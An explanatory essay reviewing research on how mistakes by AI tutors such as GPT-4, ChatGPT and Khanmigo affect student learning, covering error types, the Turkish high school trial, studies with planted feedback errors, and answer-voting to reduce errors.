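# How errors by AI tutors affect what students learn

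## What counts as an error, and how learning is measured

An AI tutor is a large language model (LLM), or a product built on one, that a student uses for hints, explanations, answers or feedback. An LLM is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and writes replies to whatever a user types. Some students use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, while others use products made for study, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo. All of these systems sometimes give wrong or misleading help. Experiments on how those mistakes affect students have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers counted different things as errors and measured learning in different ways.

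A statistics course at the University of Munich supplies a typical mistake. In early 2024, 70 students there sat a mock exam on a platform called StudyLabs, which passed their answers to OpenAI's GPT-4 and returned written feedback. One question involved a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others. Here it predicted a household's holiday spending from its income and from whether it had children. The exam defined the children variable as a yes or no: 1 for one or more children, 0 for none. In 30 messages GPT-4 treated it as a count, and one of these listed the variables as "income and the number of children in the household", as Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) report in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*

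The step looks sensible, and a first-term student could easily have made the same mistake alone. Suppose the formula adds a flat 200 euros for having children (an invented figure). For a family with three children, the correct prediction rises by 200 euros, but GPT-4's reading raises it by 600. For a family with one child, both readings add 200 euros, so a student who checks the advice against that case won't find the error.

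Several things still have to happen before the mistake lowers a student's mark in the real exam. The student has to read the reply, but students often don't consult the tutor at all. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports that in a two-year trial of Khanmigo in American middle schools, students who got something wrong during a session turned to the tutor only 17% of the time. The student then has to miss the mistake. Researchers call noticing it detection. Even a student who misses the mistake may not take it in, because they skimmed the message or trusted the lecture notes more, and one who accepts it may forget it before the exam. An absorbed error is a wrong idea that gets through all these stages and that the student later uses without the AI. If 7 replies in 100 are wrong and a student reads them all, spots two, ignores one and forgets two more, two wrong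 ideas reach the exam.

The students who most need help are probably the least able to spot a tutor's errors. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025), on assistants in computer science courses, says that errors are hardest to spot for learners who are already confused, and doubts that an on-screen warning helps much. Spotting an error takes time and reduces trust, but Herklotz and colleagues think that a student who confidently catches a mistake and works through it could end up knowing the material better. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) grants that one could argue for such "productive" tutor errors, but still treats most false feedback as something to get rid of.

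### Kinds of error

A wrong final answer is the easiest error to count, and often the easiest to catch, since a student may be able to check it against an answer key or a classmate's answer. An arithmetic slip inside a solution is usually minor for a student who knows the method and can redo the sum, but a student who doesn't know the method won't understand that step.

A tutor's reasoning can be wrong even when its answer is right. In fourteen of the Munich messages, GPT-4 explained how to calculate chi-squared, a statistic that measures how strongly two categories go together. It gave the formula for one of the two valid methods but described the steps of the other, so a student could not have matched the words to the symbols.

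Wrongly judging a student's work is a different sort of mistake, because it concerns what the student already believes. In ten cases GPT-4 rejected a correct reading of a coefficient over whether to write 0.3021 euros or 30 cents. In 34 others it took its figures from an earlier table in the exam, and it told one student who had used the right table that they had "apparently used the wrong table". In the opposite mistake, false confirmation, the tutor tells a student that wrong work is right, which gives them no reason to look again.

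Some replies are true but incomplete in a way that misleads. Six GPT-4 messages ruled out two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, saying these "measure the relationship between two continuous variables". Spearman's can do that, but it also works on ordered categories, such as school grades, which GPT-4 didn't mention. A student who takes the explanation as complete will reject Spearman's on an exam question about ranked data, where it is a standard choice.

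Herklotz and colleagues sorted the mistakes by how visible they were. Some were mainly distracting, as when GPT-4 invented birds and fishes in a question about cats and dogs, or made up a few German words. Others were fluent, wrong explanations that a beginner has little chance of recognizing as wrong. Of 2,389 messages, 167 (7%) contained an error, on a broad definition that included anything likely to confuse a first-semester student. Most of these errors were in messages about wrong answers. Calculated from the published counts, about 11% of the messages on wrong answers contained a mistake, against under 3% of those on right answers.

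### A good answer from a faulty dialogue

Most tests of LLMs in mathematics check the final answer. Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Final Answers*, checked the whole conversation as well. They first tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, on 110 college algebra problems from Apprentice Tutors, an older, hand-written tutoring program that supplied the correct solutions. The models reached the right final answer 85.5% of the time. GPT-4o did best, at 97.3%.

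In the second part, evaluators played the student. They gave each model 30 problems and asked it to guide them toward the solution without revealing it, which produced 150 dialogues. Two reviewers then scored each dialogue from 1 to 4 on clarity, feedback, support matched to the student's needs, problem-solving strategies and encouragement. A total above 10 out of 20 counted as high quality. The reviewers also marked a dialogue as correct only if every reply was correct.

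About 90% of the dialogues passed as high quality and 88.6% reached the right final answer, but only 56.6% were free of errors. The gap was clearest for GPT-4, with 93.3% of its dialogues rated high quality and fewer than half entirely correct. This is less surprising given that none of the five scoring criteria covers whether the algebra is right, and a dialogue rated "fair" on four of them and "good" on the fifth would pass. The reviewers also noted six cases where faulty steps led to a correct final answer, and four where the model refused to accept a student's correct answer.

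The 56.6% depends on how long the dialogues ran, because a single bad reply fails the whole dialogue. If each reply has a 93% chance of being sound, as in Munich, and mistakes occur at random, then eight replies in a row are all sound about 56% of the time. An error rate of 7% per message and one of 43% per conversation can therefore describe much the same tutor. Reviewers also sometimes disagreed about what was correct. For o1-preview, one reviewer passed 22 of 30 dialogues and the other passed 15.

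These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British classroom trial of Google's LearnLM supervised by human tutors, found five factual errors in 3,617 drafted messages. But Gupta and colleagues' finding that sounding like a good tutor is separate from being right does not depend on the year. Their study involved no real students, because they did not want to expose learners to wrong guidance, so it measures only how often the tutor errs, not how those errors affect students.

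### Why accuracy became a question at all

For decades, developers of tutoring software hardly had to ask how often it was wrong, because people wrote its hints and rules by hand. Gupta and colleagues describe intelligent tutoring systems of this kind, such as Apprentice Tutors, as designed to be 100% accurate. Any mistake in one is a bug that someone can find and fix once for every student. But building these systems took a lot of work, because developers had to anticipate each mistake a student might make and write a response to it, which Asher and colleagues call the "authoring problem". Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, describe the early systems as slow and expensive to build for that reason.

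With an LLM, a developer can now make a conversational tutor for almost any subject from a single prompt. But the model writes each reply fresh, and usually nobody reads it before the student does. Supplying correct solutions doesn't prevent mistakes either, since GPT-4 had the lecturers' answers in Munich and still made them. *TutorGym* (2025) put LLMs in the place of existing hand-written tutors. The models chose a correct next step 52 to 70% of the time, and did no better than chance at labelling students' wrong steps as wrong. Gupta and colleagues concluded that, as standalone tutors, LLMs were arguably a "regression". That verdict looks harsh for newer models, but it explains why people started measuring these errors.

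### Measuring what the student learned

Three hypothetical classes study the same material, and all three score 40 out of 100 on a test before they begin. One class works without AI, one uses a chatbot that gives answers, and one uses a tutor that gives hints.

| Class | Test before | Practice score | Unaided test | Learning gain | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40 | 55 | 56 | 16 | n/a |
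| Chatbot that gives answers | 40 | 80 | 52 | 12 | 4 points lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 40 | 75 | 60 | 20 | 4 points higher |

The practice score measures how well students do while they have the AI's help. They then take the unaided test without the AI, and the learning gain is the rise in their scores from the first test to this one. The class with no AI is the no-help control, which shows how much students would have improved just by working on the material.

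In the table, the answer-giving chatbot produces the best practice scores and the worst learning. Practice scores include the chatbot's work as well as the student's, so a student who copies a solution gets the mark but skips the effort of finding the method, which is where much of the learning happens. In a real Turkish high school trial, students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students working alone but scored 17% worse on the test, as KQED reported in *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Likewise, when students copy a chatbot's wrong answer, their practice scores drop at once, but this alone does not show that they believed it or will repeat it in an exam.

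A test measures unaided performance only if students can't use AI during it, and published studies are often unclear about whether they could. *The Wrong Test* (2026) examines a well-known meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Deng and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT improved performance. Of its 51 studies, nine let students use ChatGPT during the test, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it. Adak and colleagues surveyed 88 studies of LLM tutoring and found that ten measured human learning directly, and just one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new kinds of problem.

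To compare results from different tests, researchers convert them into standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of students' scores. If scores in the invented classes typically differ from the average by 16 points, a 4-point difference is 0.25 SD. The same SD value can represent different point differences on different tests. Asher and colleagues taught 400 adults to turn word problems about fences into equations, and a lead of 9 percentage points was 0.24 SD because scores on their short test varied so much. In Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues' *StudentBench* (2026), a large trial of tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, 0.25 SD was only about 4 points. The researchers divided by the spread of learning gains on a longer test.

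The measured benefit of an AI tutor depends on the comparison group. Northcutt and colleagues gave students an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor, or an hour of videos unrelated to the GRE. AI tutoring beat the videos by 6.15 percentage points and matched the human tutors. But the researchers acknowledge that no group practised GRE questions alone, so some of the gain may come from practice rather than from the tutor. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, scores on one type of question rose from 15% to 64%, and the rise was similar in all four groups, including one that saw only the correct answer after each attempt, with no explanation. Testing only the group with an LLM tutor would have made the whole improvement look like the tutor's effect.

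How large Khanmigo's effect looks also depends on what it is compared with. Asher and colleagues put it at 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, a small gain over ordinary schooling. That is close to what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without generative AI (roughly 0.10 SD) and far below the 0.32 SD that a meta-analysis found for human tutoring.

For Herklotz and colleagues, the realistic alternative to GPT-4 was no individual feedback for most of the roughly 300 students in their course. Compared with no feedback, a tutor can make a fair number of mistakes and still leave students better off, as long as its accuracy stays above some break-even point. The same tutor would have to be more accurate to improve on a good textbook.

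## A Turkish high school trial in which the chatbot was wrong half the time

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI tutors, which is also the source of the KQED figures above. In the autumn of 2023, the researchers gave some classes at a large Turkish high school one of two GPT-4 chatbots, while other classes had only their course books and notes. The plainer chatbot was wrong about half the time, and students who practised with it did worse in the exam than students who had no chatbot. The researchers tested whether the wrong answers caused the worse results and concluded that they did not, though the evidence is only suggestive and imprecise.

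Nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic at the board, then students worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam without laptops. Only the practice period differed between classes.

Control classes had no devices. "GPT Base" classes got laptops with a chat window much like ChatGPT's, where GPT-4's instructions contained the problem and told it to help the student solve it. "GPT Tutor" classes got the same window and model, but the instructions also drew on material from the school's teachers. They included the correct solution and common student mistakes, and told GPT-4 to give hints and never the full solution. For example, one practice problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to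 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Tutor's instructions gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and warned that a student might take the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

The researchers assigned whole classes to the three conditions. The school already placed students in classes at random, except in honours classes, which the researchers left out of the main analysis, leaving 839 students. Both the practice problems and the exam counted toward students' grades, and outside graders marked the papers.

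| Class | Practice score | Compared with control | Unaided exam | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | n/a | 32.1 | n/a |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 48% higher | 26.7 | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 127% higher | 31.7 | 1% lower |

The scores are out of 100. For the two GPT groups, they are the control average plus each chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions. A chatbot that is wrong half the time can still raise practice scores a lot when students working alone earn only 28. GPT Tutor's small exam difference could easily be chance, so it seems to have prevented the loss without improving exam scores, although some later trials of AI tutors have found gains.

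The published abstract gives the same three percentages as the 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which contains the detailed analysis of errors. The published title adds the words "without guardrails". Donohue and Christensen (2024) wrote a re-analysis, also called *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In a 2026 update, they added the researchers' released data and got the same main coefficients.

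GPT Base very probably hurt exam performance, but the size of the loss is unclear. The 17% loss equals 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.20 SD. Donohue and Christensen give a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 9.8 marks, or 3% to 31% of the control classes' score, and judge the trial only marginally large enough to detect a loss of this size. The unadjusted comparison of averages that Bastani and colleagues registered in advance gives a loss of 3.5 marks, or 11%.

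### How often GPT-4 was wrong

Bastani and colleagues did not mark the replies that students actually received. They took the most common kind of request to GPT Base, "What is the answer?", and sent it ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, starting afresh each time. Then they sorted the replies by hand. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time. In 42% of replies it used a wrong method, which the researchers call a logical error. In the other 8% it used the right method but miscalculated, an arithmetic error. (The rounded figures add up to 101.)

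A tenth-grade problem from the trial helps to show the difference between logical and arithmetic errors. It asks how many ways 12 people can form 3 teams of 4. There are 495 ways to choose one team and 70 ways to choose another from the remaining eight people, and the last four form the third. Multiplying gives 34,650, but this counts every split six times, once for each order in which the same three teams could be chosen, so the answer is 5,775. A reply that stopped at 34,650 would contain a logical error, while one that divided by six but wrote 5,575 would contain an arithmetic error.

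These error rates are approximate. Requests like "What is the answer?" made up 31% of students' first messages to GPT Base, and GPT-4 may have done better or worse when students asked in other ways. Also, with only ten replies per problem, a true error rate of 50% could easily be measured as 30% or 70%. Still, the rates varied a great deal from problem to problem, which let the researchers look for the errors' effects in the exam.

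### Following the wrong answers into the exam

For each exam problem, teachers wrote a practice problem on the same idea. The team problem, for instance, appears to be paired with one about dividing 15 people into teams A, B and C. If GPT-4's mistakes misled students, GPT Base classes should have scored furthest below control classes on exam problems whose paired practice problems GPT-4 usually got wrong. Control classes' scores show how hard each problem was for students who never saw the chatbot.

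Bastani and colleagues built this comparison into a regression. It estimates the effect of GPT Base on a problem that GPT-4 always answered correctly, and then how that effect changes as GPT-4's error rate goes up. Let L be the share of GPT-4's replies to the practice problem that contained a logical error, and A the share with an arithmetic error. In marks out of 100, compared with the control classes, the estimates are:

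- Effect on the practice problem = 36.2 − 44.8 × L − 49.2 × A
- Effect on the matching exam problem = −3.5 − 2.9 × L − 9.9 × A

Consistently wrong help greatly lowers practice marks but has little effect on exam marks. On a practice problem where GPT-4 always used a wrong method (L = 1, A = 0), GPT Base students would score 8.6 marks below the control classes. On one that GPT-4 always solved, they would score 36.2 marks above, a difference of about 45 marks. On the matching exam problems, they would score 6.4 and 3.5 marks below the control classes respectively, a difference of about 3.

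The same formulas, filled in with GPT-4's average error rates, divide the overall effects into parts.

| Part of GPT Base's effect | Practice | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| With no errors at all | +36.2 | −3.5 |
| Logical errors (42% of replies) | −18.8 | −1.2 |
| Arithmetic errors (8% of replies) | −3.9 | −0.8 |
| Total | about +13 | −5.5 |

The totals are close to the effects that the researchers measured directly (+13.8 and −5.4 in their problem-by-problem analysis), so the breakdown is at least consistent with the main result. On these estimates, errors cancelled nearly two thirds of what GPT Base could have added to practice scores and accounted for 2.0 of the 5.5 marks that students lost in the exam, just over a third.

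That share is very uncertain. Based on the published standard errors, and assuming the two error estimates vary independently, GPT-4's mistakes might have lowered students' exam scores by as much as 5.4 marks or raised them by as much as 1.4. With no errors, the effect could range from a loss of 8.8 marks to a gain of 1.8. Either effect could account for the whole loss, and neither is clearly different from zero.

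### Errors or copying?

Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to copying. They argue that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", copying its answers, and so weren't ready to solve similar problems alone. An accurate chatbot could do the same harm. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, writes that students "would blindly copy these flawed answers", which readers could easily take to mean that the flaws were the problem.

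The small effect of logical errors on the exam is some evidence that students weren't reading the solutions. Another sign is that arithmetic and logical errors lowered practice scores about equally. These students knew arithmetic fairly well, so if they had been reading the solutions, they should have caught more of the arithmetic errors, and those errors should have lowered scores less. But I expect many careful readers follow a method without redoing each multiplication, so the second result is weaker evidence than it first seems.

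In the chat logs for each of the four sessions, between about half and two thirds of students' first messages to GPT Base either asked for the answer or just pasted in the question. Students using GPT Tutor changed their approach as they got used to it, and by the fourth session their most common first message was their own attempt at an answer. They also spent about two minutes longer per session on the chatbot than students using GPT Base, who averaged 15.5 minutes.

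Bastani and colleagues found no sign that students with higher earlier grades lost fewer marks in the exam. The estimated loss was 4.2 marks for students with below-median grades and 6.8 for those above the median, a difference well within chance. This is another hint that errors did not cause most of the loss, because stronger students should be better at spotting a wrong method.

Copying may have protected students from GPT-4's mistakes. A student who copies "34,650" without reading the explanation loses the practice mark but doesn't learn a wrong way to count teams. The trial therefore provides little evidence about students who read a chatbot's explanations closely and believe them, since few GPT Base users seem to have done so.

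The regression could also miss some of the harm from errors, because it measures only their effect on the matching exam problem. If bad explanations confused students about the whole topic, or wasted time they needed for other problems, that harm would be counted in the 3.5 marks attributed to GPT Base with no errors. The rough error rates would also tend to make the estimated effect of errors too small, though the same rates predicted practice scores very well.

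The paired problems were also not identical. In the exam problem about 15 people, the teams have names, so the order matters and the answer is 3,003 × 252 = 756,756, with no division by six. A student who had learned the faulty method from the practice problem, multiplying without then dividing, would get this one right, and the error would look like successful learning.

GPT Tutor's students never saw GPT Base's replies, so GPT Base's error rates shouldn't predict their exam marks, but they do. As GPT Base's logical error rate goes from 0 to 1, the estimated exam effect falls by 8.6 marks for GPT Tutor classes, compared with 2.9 marks for GPT Base's own users. For the same change in the arithmetic error rate, the estimated effect for GPT Tutor classes rises by 9.5 marks. Perhaps the problems that GPT-4 got wrong were ones where chatbot practice of any kind taught students less. When GPT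 Base classes are compared with GPT Tutor classes instead of control classes, the estimated exam effect of GPT Base's errors changes from a loss to a gain of about 0.8 marks. These figures are also uncertain, but they make it harder to argue that errors were the main cause of GPT Base users' lower exam marks.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the correct solutions and in holding back the answers. Either change could explain why its students did better on the exam, so comparing the two chatbots' overall results can't separate their effects. That would have required one chatbot that gave correct answers outright and another that gave hints containing mistakes. Bastani and colleagues also didn't measure how often GPT Tutor's hints were wrong. They expected mistakes to be rare because it had the solutions, though GPT-4 made mistakes in Munich even with the lecturers' answers.

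### Copying from a chatbot that is right

The 51% figure is for GPT-4 in late 2023, and current models do far better on school mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, two American contests for strong high school students whose problems are harder than most in the Turkish trial. *YKS Uniform*, a set of 1,854 questions spanning the Turkish high school curriculum, is closer to the trial's material. Its questions are written in the style of the university entrance exam, from which the teachers took some of the trial's problems. The best of ten models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 84.7% right across all subjects.

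Some models still handle images poorly. In *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a test built from school exams, the open model Qwen3-VL-235B's score dropped from 82.5% to 56.0% when the questions came only as images. A student who photographs a worksheet may get worse help than one who types the question.

The regression predicts that an error-free GPT Base would have raised practice scores by 36 marks, as much as GPT Tutor did. Removing the errors shrinks the predicted exam loss only from 5.5 marks to 3.5. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets could not tell a class that was copying correct answers from one that was working through hints.

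Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran a study close to the missing comparison. They recruited 354 American adults online to solve fraction problems and gave about half of them GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had supplied GPT-5 with each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Participants who had used the sidebar version solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout.

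Part of that gap may come from the researchers' decision to drop anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, since a weak participant with GPT-5 could qualify by copying its answers. So Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 people, screening them with a short test before the AI became available. The gap narrowed to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 SD. That is about the size of the exam loss in Turkey, even though participants in this experiment could get correct answers on request.

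The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. These groups had done similarly well on the first short test. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the task.

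Lack of effort could also explain part of the overall result. Participants' answers had no consequences for them, and in the first experiment, people whose AI access had been removed skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. Some may have skipped problems they knew how to solve. In Turkey, the exam counted toward students' grades, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation there.

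Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, changed how often people asked for answers. Their 704 participants also practised fractions, most of them with an LLM assistant that offered guidance first and gave complete solutions only on request. Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their skills. The message cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half and raised the odds of solving a problem on the later unaided test by about 50%. Because the researchers randomised who saw the message, personality can't explain the difference, though the message may also have made people try harder in general.

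In the same experiment, people who had practised with the assistant did not do significantly worse on the unaided test than people who had practised without AI, which suggests that access to answers doesn't always hurt learning. That may be because the assistant gave guidance first, so getting the full answer took an extra step.

Maier and colleagues cite research on tutoring systems from before LLMs, where learners who kept clicking for hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less. Errors probably did not cause this, since people wrote the hints by hand. Together with the two fraction experiments, this research supports the crutch explanation more strongly than the Turkish data does alone. GPT-4's mistakes may still have added to the loss.

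### What students thought they had learned

After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked students how much they had learned and how well they thought they had done. GPT Base students rated both about as highly as control students did, though their exam marks were lower. GPT Tutor students believed they had done better than the control group, but their marks were about the same. They also rated the practice session as more useful.

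The researchers also asked students how much of their exam time, which was up to 30 minutes, they would give up to use the chatbot during the exam. GPT Base students offered about 2.2 minutes more than control students, and GPT Tutor students about 3.7 minutes more.

Students had little chance to correct these impressions, because the exam came straight after practice and the outside graders marked the papers later. A GPT Base student could sit the exam without knowing that an answer they had copied was wrong, or that they couldn't have found a right answer alone.

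## Maths hints with the errors removed and with the errors left in

Two linked experiments in maths tutoring software come closer than the Turkish trial to isolating the effect of an AI's mistakes. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) discarded ChatGPT's wrong hints before any learner saw them. Learners gained about as much from the remaining hints as from hints written by human tutors. A year later, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues left mistakes in on purpose. Learners whose feedback always contained a mistake still improved more than learners who got no feedback.

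The second result probably depends on how easy the mistakes were to spot. Older research in which students learn by finding errors in worked solutions gives some idea of when mistakes help.

### Hints from an early ChatGPT

Pardos and Bhandari ran their experiment between February and May 2023, using the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. They built the experiment on OATutor, open-source tutoring software with questions from free textbooks and hints from Berkeley undergraduates with tutoring experience. They took one lesson from each of four textbooks. Three lessons covered algebra, from simple equations to finding the equation of a line, and the fourth covered independent and mutually exclusive events in statistics.

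The researchers produced each hint by pasting the problem into ChatGPT with no other instructions. It replied with a full worked solution, typically about 350 words long. Bhandari then checked that each solution had the right answer, sound working and no inappropriate language, and dropped any problem whose solution failed. Checking took about 38 seconds a hint.

Six other undergraduates separately marked ChatGPT's solutions to measure how often it was wrong, and their marks agreed closely. The paper reports a failure rate of 32%, or about 24 of 75 problems. Its breakdown by subject adds up to 23 of 74, which hardly changes the rate (31%). Every failed solution had both a wrong answer and wrong working.

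The failure rate across the whole textbooks may have been higher, because the researchers' rule was to replace any lesson that had fewer than eight problems with sound solutions with another from the same book. The intermediate algebra lesson had exactly the minimum of eight, since 7 of its 15 solutions failed.

For the learning experiment, Pardos and Bhandari recruited 394 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered them eight dollars each. Everyone answered three test questions, worked through five practice problems, and then answered the same three questions again. During practice, the software told everyone whether their answers were right and let them ask for the final answer and paste it in. One group had no help beyond this, a second could also open ChatGPT's worked solutions, and a third could also open the human tutors' hints.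 The researchers excluded 120 people who had skipped or not finished some part, which left 274.

| Help during practice | Learners | Test before | Test after | Learning gain (points) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT hints | 98 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 | 8 min 13 s |
| Human-written hints | 86 | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 | 7 min 58 s |
| No hints | 90 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 | 5 min 40 s |

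The ChatGPT group's lead over the no-hint group was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The human-hint group's lead narrowly missed significance, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two kinds of hint. So the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT's hints are better than human ones, and in an earlier pilot with 77 people, the human hints did better.

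The evidence that the ChatGPT hints helped is stronger than the evidence for how much they helped. The ChatGPT group began 12 points below the no-hint group, which left it more room to improve, and finished only 3.5 points above. Part of the starting gap arose because random assignment gave the ChatGPT group more people with the hardest lesson, college algebra (28 of 98, against 18 of 90). But in each of the four lessons, the ChatGPT group gained 7 to 26 points more than the no-hint group.

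The no-hint group could ask for answers, much as GPT Base's users could in Turkey, and learned very little. In this study, explanations seem to have mattered more than answers, though Asher and colleagues found no such advantage for explanations in their fence problems. Extra time may also explain the difference, because both hint groups spent over two minutes longer on the session than the no-hint group.

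In MindShift's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, the journalist Jill Barshay doubts that the gains would carry over to schools. The researchers paid adults to do maths, and nearly a third still didn't complete the work. Barshay expects many children, especially struggling ones, to find learning from a computer even less engaging.

### Taking a vote among ten answers

Hand-checking is slow for a whole textbook, and impossible if the AI writes each hint while the student waits. Pardos and Bhandari therefore tried a method called self-consistency, which works like a vote:

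1. Ask the model the same question ten times, starting afresh each time.
2. Group together the replies that have the same final answer.
3. Keep the answer from the largest group, choosing at random if two groups tie.

One of the algebra problems used the equation 5y + 3 = 10y − 4, whose solution is y = 7/5. A model that makes a sign error when moving the 4 across gets −1/5. If six replies give 7/5, three give −1/5 and one gives something else, 7/5 wins the vote, and nobody has to know the right answer in advance.

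The vote works when the correct replies agree with one another and the wrong ones don't. If each reply has a 70% chance of being right and the wrong replies spread evenly over three different answers, the vote picks the right answer about 98% of the time. If the wrong replies all give the same answer, that falls to about 90%. The vote makes results worse for a model that is right only 30% of the time and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, because it then picks the wrong answer about 90% of the time.

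Pardos and Bhandari had the six undergraduates apply the method to ChatGPT's replies in all four lessons.

| Lesson | Wrong without the vote | Wrong after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

ChatGPT's algebra mistakes must have been mostly scattered, since the vote removed nearly all of them. In statistics, it probably kept making the same mistake on a few problems. Barshay considers a 13% error rate too high for students who are still learning the subject.

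A vote on final answers also can't catch a faulty explanation that reaches the right answer. This didn't matter for the solutions in this study, where wrong working always came with a wrong answer. But GPT-4's muddled chi-squared explanations in Munich could have passed such a vote, and essay feedback has no final answer to vote on.

The size of the winning group might also be useful, since ten matching replies out of ten is a better sign than four out of ten. A developer could have the tutor warn students when the vote is close. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* similarly recommends that a system that can't tell whether a solution is correct should say so and not sound authoritative. Students would still get no warning when the model makes the same mistake in nearly every reply.

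Learners in Pardos and Bhandari's study read hints that Bhandari had checked by hand, so the experiment didn't test hints checked only by the vote. The 17-point gain is therefore evidence about accurate hints, even though the same paper reports an error rate of 32%. The gain doesn't show that algebra was ready for "completely autonomous educational content generation", as Pardos and Bhandari concluded. Where errors remained, they advised developers to present ChatGPT as an "imperfect robot" or a fellow learner, so that students would read its hints critically.

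### Feedback with a mistake every time

In a preregistered experiment, Steinbach and colleagues tested what happens when learners do see the mistakes. They used an open-source tutoring platform to give 252 people twelve maths problems on three topics, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group received AI feedback that was always correct, one received feedback with a mistake in half of the messages, one received feedback with a mistake in every message, and one received no feedback. For each topic, learners answered the same two questions before and after, and the researchers measured learning as the rise in their scores.

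The always-correct and always-wrong groups both improved significantly, and by more than the no-feedback group. The always-wrong group also spent longer on the problems than the no-feedback group and reported more confusion. The more mistakes the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was.

Steinbach and colleagues report that the half-wrong group neither improved significantly nor did significantly better than the group given no feedback. Taken literally, this means feedback that is wrong half the time is worse than feedback that is always wrong. This may be because learners who find the first few messages wrong can distrust the rest, while learners whose feedback is right half the time have to judge each message separately.

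But chance is at least as good an explanation. With about 63 people in each group, an experiment like this can reliably detect only differences of about half an SD or more. The half-wrong group could have gained nearly as much as the other two without its gain reaching significance. The result also doesn't establish that wrong feedback taught people as well as correct feedback. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of a third of an SD between those groups, which is larger than the 0.20 SD that GPT Base users lost in the Turkish exam.

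The study's extended abstract contradicts itself about how useful learners found the feedback. According to one sentence, the always-wrong group rated it more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but according to another, rated usefulness fell as mistakes increased. The second version fits better with the accuracy ratings. In *Can AI feedback help us learn better?* (2025), Meyer, one of the study's four researchers, also writes that there is reason to assume that motivation drops as mistakes increase. But motivation isn't the same as usefulness, so the question is still open.

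Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the always-wrong group learned because its members noticed the mistakes, spent more time on the feedback and so thought harder about the maths. Meyer likewise says that students can still learn as long as they notice the mistakes, but adds that this early finding should be treated with caution.

The data on prior knowledge only partly support this explanation. People who did well on the first test were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate. If people learn by noticing mistakes, this group should also have learned more from the wrong feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to learning gains. This may be because the first test was both the measure of prior knowledge and the baseline for gains, so learners who began with full marks could not show any gain.

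### Learning by finding mistakes

Teachers gave students wrong solutions on purpose long before LLMs existed. Researchers call a worked solution with at least one wrong step an erroneous example. According to *Learning from errors?*, a study of medical students learning statistics, a well-designed erroneous example contains a common misconception, prompts that ask the student to explain the mistake, and the correct solution.

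The Turkish team problem would make a good example. The teacher could show the answer 34,650, say that it is wrong, and ask what the method counts more than once, before going through the correct solution.

*The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2022) reviews good arguments for and against teaching with worked examples that contain errors. A student can simply rely on a correct solution, but explaining why a step is wrong takes more thought, because the student has to work out which rule it breaks and when that rule applies. A student who gets stuck may also think more carefully about what they already know. But people can hold only a few new ideas in mind at once, and a beginner who is still learning the right method may have no room for a wrong one as well.

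Confusion may help students learn from errors. According to *Learning from errors?*, uncertainty can push learners to process material more deeply, and a 2019 paper on erroneous examples is titled *More confusion and frustration, better learning*. The always-wrong group in Steinbach and colleagues' experiment was more confused than the group without feedback, but that doesn't necessarily mean the feedback did harm.

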